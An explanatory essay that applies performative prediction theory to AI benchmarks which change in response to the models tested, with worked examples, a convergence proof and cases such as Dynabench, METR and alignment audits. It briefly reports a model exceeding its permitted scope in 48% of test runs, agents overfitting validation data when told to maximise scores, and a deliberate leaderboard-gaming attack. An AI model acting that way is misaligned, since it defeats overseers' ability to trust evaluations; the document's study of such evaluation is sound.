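# Performative Prediction as a Model of Benchmarks That Change in Response to AI Models

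## Predictions that change the data they are scored on

Performative prediction is the theory of predictions that change the data later used to score them. A navigation service that recommends the fastest road out of a concert can send so many cars there that the road is no longer the fastest. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The term "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence, such as "I promise", that performs an act rather than describing one. In machine learning the subject dates from 2020, and Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) survey the literature since then in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. They distinguish performative prediction from Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.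 Goodhart's law concerns people who game a measure, whereas a prediction can change its own data without anyone gaming it, as with the drivers leaving the concert.

The theory applies to AI benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. For years the standard benchmarks were fixed. Researchers then proposed dynamic benchmarks. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that these alternate between fitting models and collecting new items meant to defeat them. Here, "reactive benchmark" is a broader term for any benchmark whose items, attackers or reference data change in response to the models tested on it. A safety test is reactive if its attackers study each new release, and so is an alignment test if its makers replace the items that developers have learned to pass. In one round,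 someone releases or tests a model, the benchmark changes in response, and developers retrain. A model affects its score on a reactive benchmark through both its answers and its effect on the benchmark.

### Forecasts that alter their own outcome

Economists met this problem long before computer scientists did. In a 1928 book, Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with the mathematician John von Neumann, concluded that economic forecasting was impossible. A widely accepted forecast, he wrote, "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman, 2014, *Fortune Tellers*). Morgenstern compared forecasting to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, in which each man tries to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is doing the same, and the guessing never ends. He thought the problem was worse in an economy, which has far more than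 two players. He did not extend the argument to forecasts of natural events, which do not depend on who has heard the forecast.

The reply came in 1954 from Herbert Simon, who wrote about election forecasts, and from Grunberg and Modigliani, who wrote about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which has no effect because nobody else hears it, from a public one, which can alter events. If p is the published forecast and R(p) is the outcome that follows, the forecast comes true when R(p) = p. The 1954 result is that such a forecast exists whenever R is continuous (a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump) and its values stay within bounds.

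Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, illustrate the proof for a single number with a drawing. In a square, the forecast runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the outcome from 0 to 1 up the side. Outcome and forecast are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The outcome that follows a forecast of 0 lies on the left edge, so it cannot be below the diagonal. The outcome that follows a forecast of 1 lies on the right edge, so it cannot be above the diagonal. Any unbroken line joining these two points within the square must touch the diagonal, and the forecast where they meet stays true once published. This is the intermediate value theorem from elementary calculus; the general proof, for several quantities at once, uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

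For example, suppose that some voters in an election rally to whichever candidate seems to be losing. If a pollster publishes a forecast that one candidate will get a share p of the vote, that candidate gets 0.75 − 0.5p. A forecast of 60% therefore leads to a vote share of 45%. If the pollster corrects the forecast to 45%, the candidate gets 52.5%, and the forecast is wrong again. But a forecast of 50% is correct, because it leads to a vote share of 50%.

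The theorem establishes that a correct forecast exists but does not show how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in the 1954 argument must know R, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a richer setting, a general model of exchange under uncertainty, and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

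Continuity is also a real restriction. Schools often give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some cutoff, so the response jumps at the cutoff. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives a simple example in which an event has probability p + 0.01 if the published forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if the forecast is higher. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster who picks at random between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it is right on average, because the two errors cancel. Perdomo proves that such randomised forecasts always exist, whatever the shape of the response, provided that the predictions affect only outcomes and the outcomes are bounded. The forecaster need not know the response in advance, because an algorithm can find the forecast by publishing predictions and observing what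 follows. Its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. Morgenstern was therefore wrong about whether accurate public forecasts are possible. Whether an accurate forecast is also a good one is a separate question, which requires some definitions.

### The same problem for a model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) extends the problem from a single forecast to a model that makes many predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list three differences. The predictions come from a model of limited form, which may be unable to fit the data perfectly. The model can affect the inputs as well as the outcomes. And the predictions affect individual cases, whereas the economists of 1954 considered one central forecast that affected the whole economy.

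A model has parameters, written θ, and "the model θ" is short for the model with those parameters. A data point z consists of an input x and an outcome y; on a benchmark these would be a test item and its correct answer. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is a number that measures how badly the model θ does on z. The risk of a model is its average loss on a given distribution of data, so lower is better:

Risk(θ, D) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data points z drawn from D.

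Ordinary machine learning takes D as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, D(θ), the rule that gives the data distribution that results when someone deploys the model θ. Two kinds of risk follow:

- Performative risk is a model's risk on the distribution that its own deployment produces: PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).
- Cross-risk is a model's risk on the distribution that another model φ produced: Risk(θ, D(φ)). The usual name in the literature is decoupled performative risk.

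The risks can be arranged in a grid with one row for each model under test and one column for each model whose deployment could have produced the data. Each diagonal cell holds a model's performative risk, which is its risk on the data its own deployment produces. Every other cell holds a cross-risk. The grid can be used to define two properties, neither of which implies the other. A model is performatively stable if its deployment produces data on which no other model has a lower risk, so its diagonal entry is the lowest in its column. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all available models, so its entry is the lowest on the diagonal.

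Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, one can deploy the model, collect the resulting data, fit the best model to them and see whether it does better than the deployed one. To show that a model is optimal, one would need to know how every alternative would do on the data its own deployment would have produced, and nobody has those data.

Stability matters because developers retrain their models in practice. Repeated retraining, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimization, means fitting the best model to the data that the last model produced, deploying it, and repeating. Each new model θₜ₊₁ is the one with the lowest Risk(θ, D(θₜ)). A model is stable exactly when retraining returns it unchanged. Retraining need not reach a stable model, and whether it does depends largely on the sensitivity of the distribution map, written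 ε, which is an upper bound on how far the data distribution moves per unit of change in the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

### A coin that leans towards the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin, small enough to work through by hand. Each toss comes with an input X, which is either +1 or −1. The outcome Y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The model θ gives heads a probability of 1/2 + θX. The true probability of heads, once the model θ is in use, is

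1/2 + μX + εθX.

Here μ is the coin's bias without any influence from the forecast, and ε is how strongly the forecast shifts the coin's probability of heads towards it. ε is also the sensitivity just defined, since raising θ by one unit moves the probability of heads by ε. In this example, μ = 0.2, ε = 0.2, and the loss is the squared error, (Y − 1/2 − θX)².

To find the risk, write W for Y − 1/2. The loss is then (W − θX)², or W² − 2θWX + θ²X². W is always +1/2 or −1/2, so W² is 1/4, and X² is 1. That leaves the average of WX. If the model φ produced the data, the average of W for a given X is (μ + εφ)X, and multiplying by X gives μ + εφ. The cross-risk is therefore

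Risk(θ, D(φ)) = 1/4 − 2(μ + εφ)θ + θ².

Setting φ equal to θ gives the performative risk:

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

With the chosen numbers this is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ².

A developer who ignores the coin's reaction fits a model to tosses from before any deployment, when heads has probability 1/2 + 0.2X, and gets θ = μ = 0.2. The model's performative risk is 0.25 − 0.08 + 0.024 = 0.194. It is not stable, because deploying it raises the probability of heads at X = +1 from 0.70 to 0.74, but its forecast stays at 0.70.

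For a fixed φ, the cross-risk is smallest at θ = μ + εφ. A stable model minimizes risk on the data it produces, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25 and a performative risk of 0.1875. Repeated retraining converges to this model quickly. Starting from θ = 0, a model that forecasts 1/2 for every toss and so has no effect on the coin, successive fits give 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, each a fifth as far from 0.25 as the one before.

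The optimal model minimises the performative risk, which accounts for θ's effect on both the forecast and the coin. The minimum is about 0.1833, at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 1/3. Retraining never reaches this minimum. At X = +1 the optimal model forecasts heads with probability 0.833, but heads comes up with probability 0.767. The model has the lowest performative risk even though its forecast is wrong, because overstating the bias makes the coin more lopsided, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of lowering risk "steering", as opposed to "learning".

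The cross-risk formula fills in the relevant part of the grid:

| Model scored | Data from θ = 0 | Data from θ = 0.2 | Data from θ = 0.25 | Data from θ = 1/3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| θ = 0.2 | 0.2100 | 0.1940 | 0.1900 | 0.1833 |
| θ = 0.25 | 0.2125 | 0.1925 | 0.1875 | 0.1792 |
| θ = 1/3 | 0.2278 | 0.2011 | 0.1944 | 0.1833 |

Each model's performative risk is in the column for its own data. The optimal model has the lowest performative risk, but it ranks last or ties for last in every column, including its own. An evaluator who scored all three models on the same tosses would never pick it. Whether that is a fault in the evaluation depends on whether anyone wants a more lopsided coin, which performative risk does not measure.

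Hardt and Mendler-Dünner attribute the gap between stability and optimality to the limited form of machine-learning models. The gap in the coin example has a different cause, since the model's forecasts match the frequencies of heads exactly at θ = 0.25. A toss is random even when the forecast is perfect. This randomness adds to the squared error, and the amount of randomness depends on which model is in use. In the 1954 setting, the outcome was a single determinate number, so a forecast that came true had no error and was therefore optimal.

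The gap in error between a stable forecast and the best one can be as large as the problem allows. In Perdomo's example with the jump, the randomised forecast near 0.5 is stable and accurate on average, but the event is about as unpredictable as a fair coin toss. The forecast's squared error is about 0.25, the worst any forecast can produce in this example, while publishing 0 or 1 gives an error of 0.01.

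### Drift from outside and overfitting to a fixed test

Scores can become misleading over time for reasons unrelated to performativity, and two of these have much the same effect on a leaderboard.

Data also change for reasons unrelated to any model. Questions about current office-holders go out of date whether or not anyone releases a model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of an ageing population, which changes the patients that a hospital's model is used on. The basic framework assumes that such changes do not occur. Its distribution map depends only on the deployed model, not on the time or on earlier models, so the same model must produce the same data whenever it is deployed. An evaluator who applies the framework to a real benchmark has to find out how much of the change in the data would have happened anyway.

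It is hard to tell from the data alone whether a model caused a change in the distribution. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) observes that standard drift detectors detect changes in the distribution but cannot distinguish those the model caused from those it did not. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) reports that, in simulated data streams, drifts with different causal origins altered the distributions in different ways. The pattern of change can therefore help, but it can only narrow down the possible causes. A more direct method is to vary the predictions deliberately and see whether the data change in response.

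Gower-Winter and colleagues built a detector on that principle. It divides the range of an input into blocks and assigns predictions to them in a checkerboard pattern, regardless of what a real model would predict. After a set period, it swaps the predictions. If predictions attract or repel cases, the share of cases in a block should rise or fall with the prediction it receives, so a statistical test compares the periods. On synthetic data, the detector found the effect more reliably when each period was longer. With no effect present, it still raised an alarm in up to 20% of runs, even though the test's nominal threshold was 1%. The method also requires giving some real cases arbitrary predictions, and detection weakened as the share of such cases fell. A benchmark operator could use a gentler version by showing a new model to some of the item writers or attackers and withholding it from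 the rest.

Overfitting through repeated use is a different failure, which can happen even if the data do not change. A developer who tries many models on one hidden test set and keeps the best scorer will select partly for luck on those items. Fresh items from the same source expose this because the luck does not carry over, but they do not expose a performative effect. In the coin example, the model θ = 0.2 has a risk of 0.21 on the original coin and 0.194 on the coin as changed by its deployment. New tosses of the changed coin would only confirm the 0.194, so detecting the difference requires tosses from before the deployment.

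Repeated use has harmed benchmarks less than theory would suggest. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites replications of vision benchmarks with fresh data, which largely preserved the relative progress of models. It also cites an analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting. One explanation is that developers respond mainly to clear new records, which leak little information about the hidden items. Allouah and Duchi show that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports several criteria, because a model can then be best in many ways. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of models submitted. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to that logarithm, the test set has to grow far faster, with the square root of the number of models.

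Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two existing models and using the feedback to assemble a final one. In one version, the feedback gave the task scores of each submission that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task. The attacker's final entry then ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. When the feedback gave only new record overall scores, this happened in 49% of trials. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development leads to the same problem.

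*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) provides some direct evidence about automated researchers. AI agents improved models on eight datasets, guided by scores on a validation set. A fresh agent that received only the training data and a summary of at most 32 tokens, or word fragments, could largely reproduce the results. Such a short summary can hold little information about particular validation items, which suggests that most of the gains were genuine. When the agents instead had the validation data itself and were told to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. This excess disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short summary. In these experiments, access to the validation data and the instructions mattered more than the number of attempts.

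A reactive benchmark can have all of these problems at once, and a remedy for one may expose it to another. Replacing the items every round limits overfitting but lets the test change in response to the models. An anchor set keeps the test constant. It is a fixed set of items that the evaluator chooses without reference to any tested model and uses to score every model in every round. But developers can overfit to the anchor set through repeated use, so the evaluator has to limit the feedback they get from it.

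## Describing how a benchmark reacts to models

A distribution map specifies the data that follow a model's release, but not how the release changes them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner count dynamic benchmarks as a case of performativity and discuss them alongside data feedback loops, in which one model's output ends up in the next model's training data. Researchers mostly worry about such loops, but dynamic benchmarks "try to make a virtue" of them. The hope is that developers will learn from the failures that new test items reveal.

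To apply the theory to a particular evaluation, the evaluator has to describe the mechanism. It helps to answer five questions in this order:

1. Whose model is θ: one system, the current leader or the whole field?
2. What moves: the items, the attackers or the reference data?
3. Which measured quantity does the reaction depend on?
4. Is the reaction gradual, or does it start at a threshold?
5. Does it depend on earlier models as well as the current one?

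The choice of θ determines which developers can influence the benchmark's data through their models. If item writers always work against the model at the top of the leaderboard, θ is that model, and only its score on the resulting items is a performative risk. Every other developer's score is a cross-risk, because the items were written in response to someone else's model, and the developer cannot lower it by changing which items get written. If the makers replace a test once the top models as a group do well on it, θ stands for the whole list of current models.

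*When Predictions Shape Reality* distinguishes two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to outcomes stays the same, as when a triage system alters which patients come to a hospital. In a concept shift, the relationship itself changes. For example, a warning that a patient will be readmitted can prompt care that prevents the readmission, so the same symptoms now lead to a different outcome. New benchmark items and new attackers usually cause a covariate shift, because the correct answer to each question stays the same. Changed reference data cause a concept shift, which an evaluator can check for by marking a model's old answers against the new answer key.

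The scoring rule can also change, but it is part of the loss ℓ, which the theory holds fixed, rather than the data distribution D(θ). First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, introduced negative marks in its third batch of problems to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. Scores from before and after such a change are not comparable, even if the problems are equally hard. The evaluator should rescore the old answers under the new rule before checking whether the data distribution changed.

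Item writers never see a model's parameters. They see its answers, its accuracy in each category or its place on a leaderboard. If s(θ) stands for whatever they see, the distribution map has the form D(θ) = F(s(θ)), and two models with the same s lead to the same data. The sensitivity ε is then easier to estimate, by comparing how far the items moved with how far s moved. Distance between parameters is a poor measure of difference in behaviour, since reordering the internal units of a neural network changes a great many parameters without changing a single answer. However, theorems about parameters do not automatically carry over to s, so their assumptions need to be checked again.

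No finite sensitivity ε describes a benchmark that its makers replace when the best score reaches a threshold. Suppose they replace a suite at 90%, and the new suite lies at a distance of 1 from the old one. Models that score 89.9% and 90.1% differ by 0.002 but lead to data that are 1 apart, so ε would have to be at least 500. The required ε grows without limit as the two scores approach the cutoff from either side. Between replacements, the benchmark does not react at all and ε is zero.

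If the same model is released twice, with other models released in between, the basic theory assumes that it is evaluated on the same data both times. This assumption usually fails for a benchmark that keeps its old items.

### Three kinds of evaluation

The questions have quite different answers for three kinds of evaluation in use today. In the first, people write test items against a live model. In the second, the makers of a fixed suite replace or extend it once models do too well. In the third, an automated alignment audit, one AI model probes another for bad behaviour and chooses each probe based on the replies so far.

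| | Items written against a live model | Suite replaced at saturation | Adaptive alignment audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose model is θ? | The target model or models | The strongest models in the field | The system under audit |
| What moves? | Items | Items, sometimes also their kind | The auditor's probes |
| Through what? | The target's answers and confidence | Success rates near the top of the scale | The target's replies |
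| Gradual? | Roughly, over many items | No, it jumps | Perhaps, on average over many runs |
| Earlier models? | Yes | Yes | No, if the auditor and its instructions stay the same |

Dynabench (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) is an example of the first kind. On this web platform, annotators try to write examples that a target model will get wrong but another person will get right. They see the model's confidence in each answer and can inspect which words influenced it, so s(θ) contains much more than an accuracy figure. In the question-answering task, an example counts as having fooled the model when the overlap between the model's answer and the annotator's falls below a cutoff. This threshold applies to each item, but across thousands of varied items, a small improvement in the model moves only a few past the cutoff, so the collection as a whole changes gradually.

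Dynabench built on an earlier dataset, Adversarial NLI, in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another. The target in the first round was a single model, while the targets in the second and third rounds were groups of stronger models also trained on data from the earlier rounds. The later items therefore depend on the whole sequence of targets. The first two rounds used Wikipedia passages and the third used text from several domains, so part of the difference between rounds two and three had nothing to do with the models. For a fourth round, Kiela and colleagues used two targets of different design, partly so that the items would not fit one model's weaknesses too closely.

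For this kind of evaluation, one must also specify which data D(θ) covers. In the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, crowd workers fooled the target model in fewer than one in ten attempts. If a benchmark keeps only the successful attempts, the same model's error rate on it is near 100%. Both figures are risks on data that the model's own deployment produced, but the first distribution contains every attempt and the second contains only those that fooled the model.

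METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, maintains a suite of the second kind. It reports a model's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. In May 2026, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November. It added tasks that should take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The benchmark therefore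 reacted about six months after the notice, and until then the strongest models had only unreliable estimates.

A time horizon is less exposed to such changes than a percentage of tasks solved. Adding longer tasks would extend the scale without changing any model's horizon if success depended only on a task's length, but it also depends on the kind of task. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, so a suite with more open-ended work can give the same model a shorter horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR accepts that an earlier expansion of the suite slightly changed the quantity it estimates, because it had updated the pool of tasks without rigid selection criteria.

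Saturation also makes the scores depend more on the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how correcting a curve-fitting mistake cut the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. Anyone comparing figures from before and after the correction would see a change that came from neither the models nor the tasks.

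FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, reached the same point in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen!* (2026, in Chinese). *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a newer Epoch benchmark of 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, chosen from 652 that were still open. Every system gets the same problems, with a budget of $300 for each, and has to prove or disprove each statement in a form that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the four other systems scored 0%.

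This set is fixed, but it is not an anchor set in the sense used here. Problems had to be open in August 2026, which excluded any that AI systems had already solved. A system that settled several Erdős problems earlier that year gets no credit for them, whereas a later system of equal ability could get credit for problems of the same difficulty. The selection is a one-time reaction to the whole field, made before the first test.

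The alignment audit reacts during the test. In Petri, an open-source tool for such audits that Anthropic released in 2025, an auditor model starts from a short written instruction and talks to the target over many turns. It plays the user, simulates tools, and can go back to try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript. Different targets give different replies and so receive different probes, which makes every score a performative risk. If the auditor, its instructions and the judge stay the same, and each audit starts afresh, auditing the same target again draws from the same distribution. This case therefore fits the basic theory more closely than the other two.

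Cross-risks are hard to obtain when an auditor adapts its messages to the target. An evaluator can give one target the opening message that another received, but the later messages respond to replies that the new target never gave. The evaluator can give the targets the same conversation up to a chosen turn and compare their answers, but this doesn't test how each target behaves when the auditor adapts to it.

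People can also change an alignment test between releases by designing new scenarios after a failure. *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test that OpenAI built in light of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The test checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. If earlier models caused the incident, Astra's result is a cross-risk, because the test targets a weakness that those models revealed. To measure Astra's performative risk, someone would need to design a test after studying Astra's own failures.

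So far, people seem to do much of this redesign. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. An auditor model can vary its probes within minutes, while a new kind of test may take months to develop. An audit can therefore have both a fast and a slow reaction, and the evaluator should describe them separately.

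### Benchmarks that depend on earlier models

The basic map depends only on the current model, so it cannot represent the old items on Dynabench or target models trained on earlier rounds. Extensions with memory let the next distribution depend on the previous distribution as well as the current model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite work in which the data move towards a long-run distribution as long as the same model stays in use.

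In a simple version, the makers replace a share δ of the items each round with items that respond to the current model:

Dₜ = (1 − δ)Dₜ₋₁ + δD(θₜ).

If δ is one half and the same model stays in place, half of the items respond to it after one round, three quarters after two and seven eighths after three. A score from the first round therefore usually understates the effect the model will eventually have on the benchmark. That score also depends on which models came before. The basic theory applies again if the evaluator waits until the old items are nearly gone or scores only the new ones. If the benchmark never removes items, the evaluator has to score the new ones separately.

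### Several developers at once

On most benchmarks, several developers' models influence the same items. In *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026) use a version of the theory in which each developer's data depend on everyone's models, D(θ¹, …, θᵐ) for m developers. In their example, when one bank tightens its lending rules, more applicants turn to other banks, so those banks' data change even though their own models did not.

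With several developers, the counterpart of stability is a stable equilibrium, in which each developer's model is the best one for the data that all the models together produce, with those data held fixed. The counterpart of optimality is a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer can lower its performative risk by switching models while the others keep theirs, counting the switch's effect on the data.

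The biased coin from the previous section shows how the number of developers matters. Suppose that m forecasters share the coin and that it leans towards the average of their forecasts. The stable model is still θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, whatever the number of forecasters. In the Nash equilibrium, each forecaster chooses

θ = μ/(1 − ε − ε/m).

A single forecaster chooses 1/3, as before. Two forecasters each choose 0.286, and ten each choose 0.256. Each of the ten has only a tenth of the influence, so overstating the bias brings little benefit but reduces accuracy just as much. Model developers therefore have little reason to steer a benchmark that responds to the average of many models.

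If writers target only the leading model, that model has all of the influence. When two models are nearly tied, a tiny improvement can also change which model's weaknesses the writers study, so the threshold problem returns. Using two targets, as Kiela and colleagues do, reduces both effects.

### Outside change mixed with reaction

Benchmarks also change for reasons of their own, as Adversarial NLI did when its texts came from new domains. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, represent the data in round t as a mixture:

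Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ.

Here D(θ) is the distribution that results from the reaction to the model, Pₜ is a distribution that the model does not affect, and αₜ is the share of the data that comes from Pₜ. Setting αₜ = 0 gives the basic theory, and setting αₜ = 1 gives ordinary drift. Pₜ may also stay constant, for example if the makers mix an anchor set into a reactive benchmark.

The outside share weakens the reaction. If α is constant, the mixture moves at most (1 − α)ε per unit of change in the model. But changes in Pₜ move the stable model, so retraining may have no single model to reach. Lee and Zrnic therefore compare each round's model with that round's stable model and add up the differences in performative risk.

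Suppose, in the coin example, that half of the tosses come from the reacting coin, with μ = ε = 0.2, and half from a coin that ignores the forecast and has a bias of 0.2. The stable model is θ = 0.222, with a risk of 0.201. If the bias of the second coin rises to 0.4, the stable model moves to 0.333 and its risk falls to 0.139. The score improves because the second coin has become easier to predict, even though neither the reaction nor anyone's skill at forecasting has changed.

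First Proof may be close to the case of α = 1. It releases a new batch of problems every few months, with the next due in January 2027. In October 2026, OpenAI's model solved seven of ten problems, two more than in the previous batch. If the organisers choose problems without regard to what models can do, the change is outside drift, and part of the gain could come from an easier batch. If they choose harder problems because models have improved, the change is a reaction, and the gain could understate the progress.

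To separate the two, an evaluator can withhold the model from some item writers, as in the previous section. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) used this design to collect training data. Over many small rounds, crowd workers wrote examples with no model to fool, with a fixed model, or with a model that the researchers kept updating. On a benchmark, the difference between the groups' items estimates the model's effect, provided the groups are comparable and do not share what they learn.

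Lee and Zrnic's reaction term has no memory, while the extensions with memory assume that past and present models fully determine the data. Dynabench has memory, but it also changes for reasons other than the models. Within one round, an evaluator can treat the old items as part of Pₜ, because the current model cannot affect them. This doesn't work over many rounds, because the current model helps determine the old items of later rounds.

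### The benchmark as the predictor

One can also reverse the roles, so that the benchmark is the predictor and the developers are the population that reacts. A benchmark score is then a prediction of how capable or safe a model is. The benchmark's design corresponds to θ, the models that developers build in response correspond to the data, and the loss is the gap between a model's score and the quality the score should measure.

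This resembles strategic classification, in which people change their behaviour to get a better result from a model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of a patient who exaggerates symptoms because a high-risk label brings extra care. Developers have similar reasons to prepare for a test. Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that technology executives tell shareholders their scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. A worse model may score higher because it "crammed better for the test". Hardt proposes training every model on the same material for the task before testing it, so that all are equally prepared.

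MMLU's questions are fixed, so in the first reading it does not react to models and ε is zero. In the reversed reading, it can have a large effect on models, because developers build different ones when investors and customers care about the score. A benchmark is performatively stable in the reversed reading if no available alternative would better measure the models that developers build in response to it. A benchmark maker who redesigns the test after each generation of models is doing repeated retraining.

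Steering also has a counterpart, in which a benchmark can become more accurate because developers start to build models that are easier to measure. For example, a test of skills that a computer can grade may measure those skills very accurately and also lead developers to concentrate on them. Its scores would then predict those skills well, while developers neglected other skills that matter more.

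The two readings differ in whether the models or the benchmark come first. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare performative optimality to a game in which one side commits to a choice and the other responds. The first reading applies when someone compares scores from successive rounds, because the benchmark is responding to the models. The second applies when someone designs a test that developers will then train for, because the benchmark comes first. The organiser of a reactive benchmark usually has to both compare scores and design tests.

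## Predicting whether repeated rounds settle

Once an evaluator has described how a benchmark reacts, it is sometimes possible to predict whether repeated rounds will settle. Suppose that a safety benchmark tests how readily models refuse requests. The number θ is a model's level of caution, and z is the level that scores best on the current items. When models become more cautious, the item writers add harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, so the best level falls:

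z = a − kθ.

Here a is the best level when the current model has θ = 0, and k is how hard the benchmark pushes away from the current model. The loss is (z − θ)²/2. A developer who retrains on the current items therefore chooses θ = z, and each round gives θₜ₊₁ = a − kθₜ. With a = 1 and a start at 0, the models are:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Stable model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
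| k = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 2/3 |
| k = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| k = 1.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.75 | −1.625 | 0.4 |

A stable model satisfies θ = a − kθ, which gives θ = a/(1 + k). This stable model exists in all three cases, but retraining approaches it only when k = 0.5. Each round moves the model to the other side of the stable value and multiplies its distance from that value by k.

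If caution runs from 0 (refusing nothing) to 1 (refusing everything), the closest a developer can get to −0.5 is 0, and the last row becomes 0, 1, 0, 1. Divergence on a real benchmark would probably look like this, with models alternating between the two extremes.

### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition under which retraining settles. It uses the gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ, which is the list of its slopes with respect to each of the model's parameters. There are three assumptions:

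- The distribution map has a finite sensitivity ε, as defined earlier: the earth mover's distance between D(θ) and D(φ) is at most ε‖θ − φ‖, where ‖θ − φ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two models' parameters.
- The loss is strongly convex with constant γ > 0, so it curves upwards at least as steeply as a parabola with curvature γ. Formally, ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; φ) + ∇ℓ(z; φ)·(θ − φ) + (γ/2)‖θ − φ‖² for all θ, φ and z.
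- The loss is jointly smooth with constant β. The gradient changes by at most β per unit of change in the parameters, and by at most β per unit of change in the data point.

If εβ/γ < 1, there is exactly one stable model, θ_PS, and retraining converges to it from any starting point:

‖θₜ − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖.

In the caution example, the gradient is θ − z. It changes by one unit when either θ or z does, so β = γ = 1. Raising θ by one unit moves the target by k, so ε = k, and the condition becomes k < 1.

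The proof compares two deployed models, θ and φ. Write G(θ) for the model that retraining produces from the data in D(θ), and G(φ) for the one it produces from D(φ). Now consider the gradient of the risk at G(φ). On D(φ) it is zero, because G(φ) minimises the risk there. (The full proof also covers a minimum at the edge of the allowed range.) Replacing D(φ) with D(θ) moves the data by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, so by smoothness the gradient grows to at most βε‖θ − φ‖. But G(θ) is the minimum on D(θ), and strong convexity means that the gradient at G(φ) is at least γ times the distance between G(φ) and G(θ). Putting the two bounds together gives

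‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖.

Retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining is therefore a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it has exactly one fixed point, the stable model. There can't be two, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together. One exists because the changes from round to round shrink geometrically, so the models converge to a limit. Taking φ to be the stable model gives the rate of convergence, since each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

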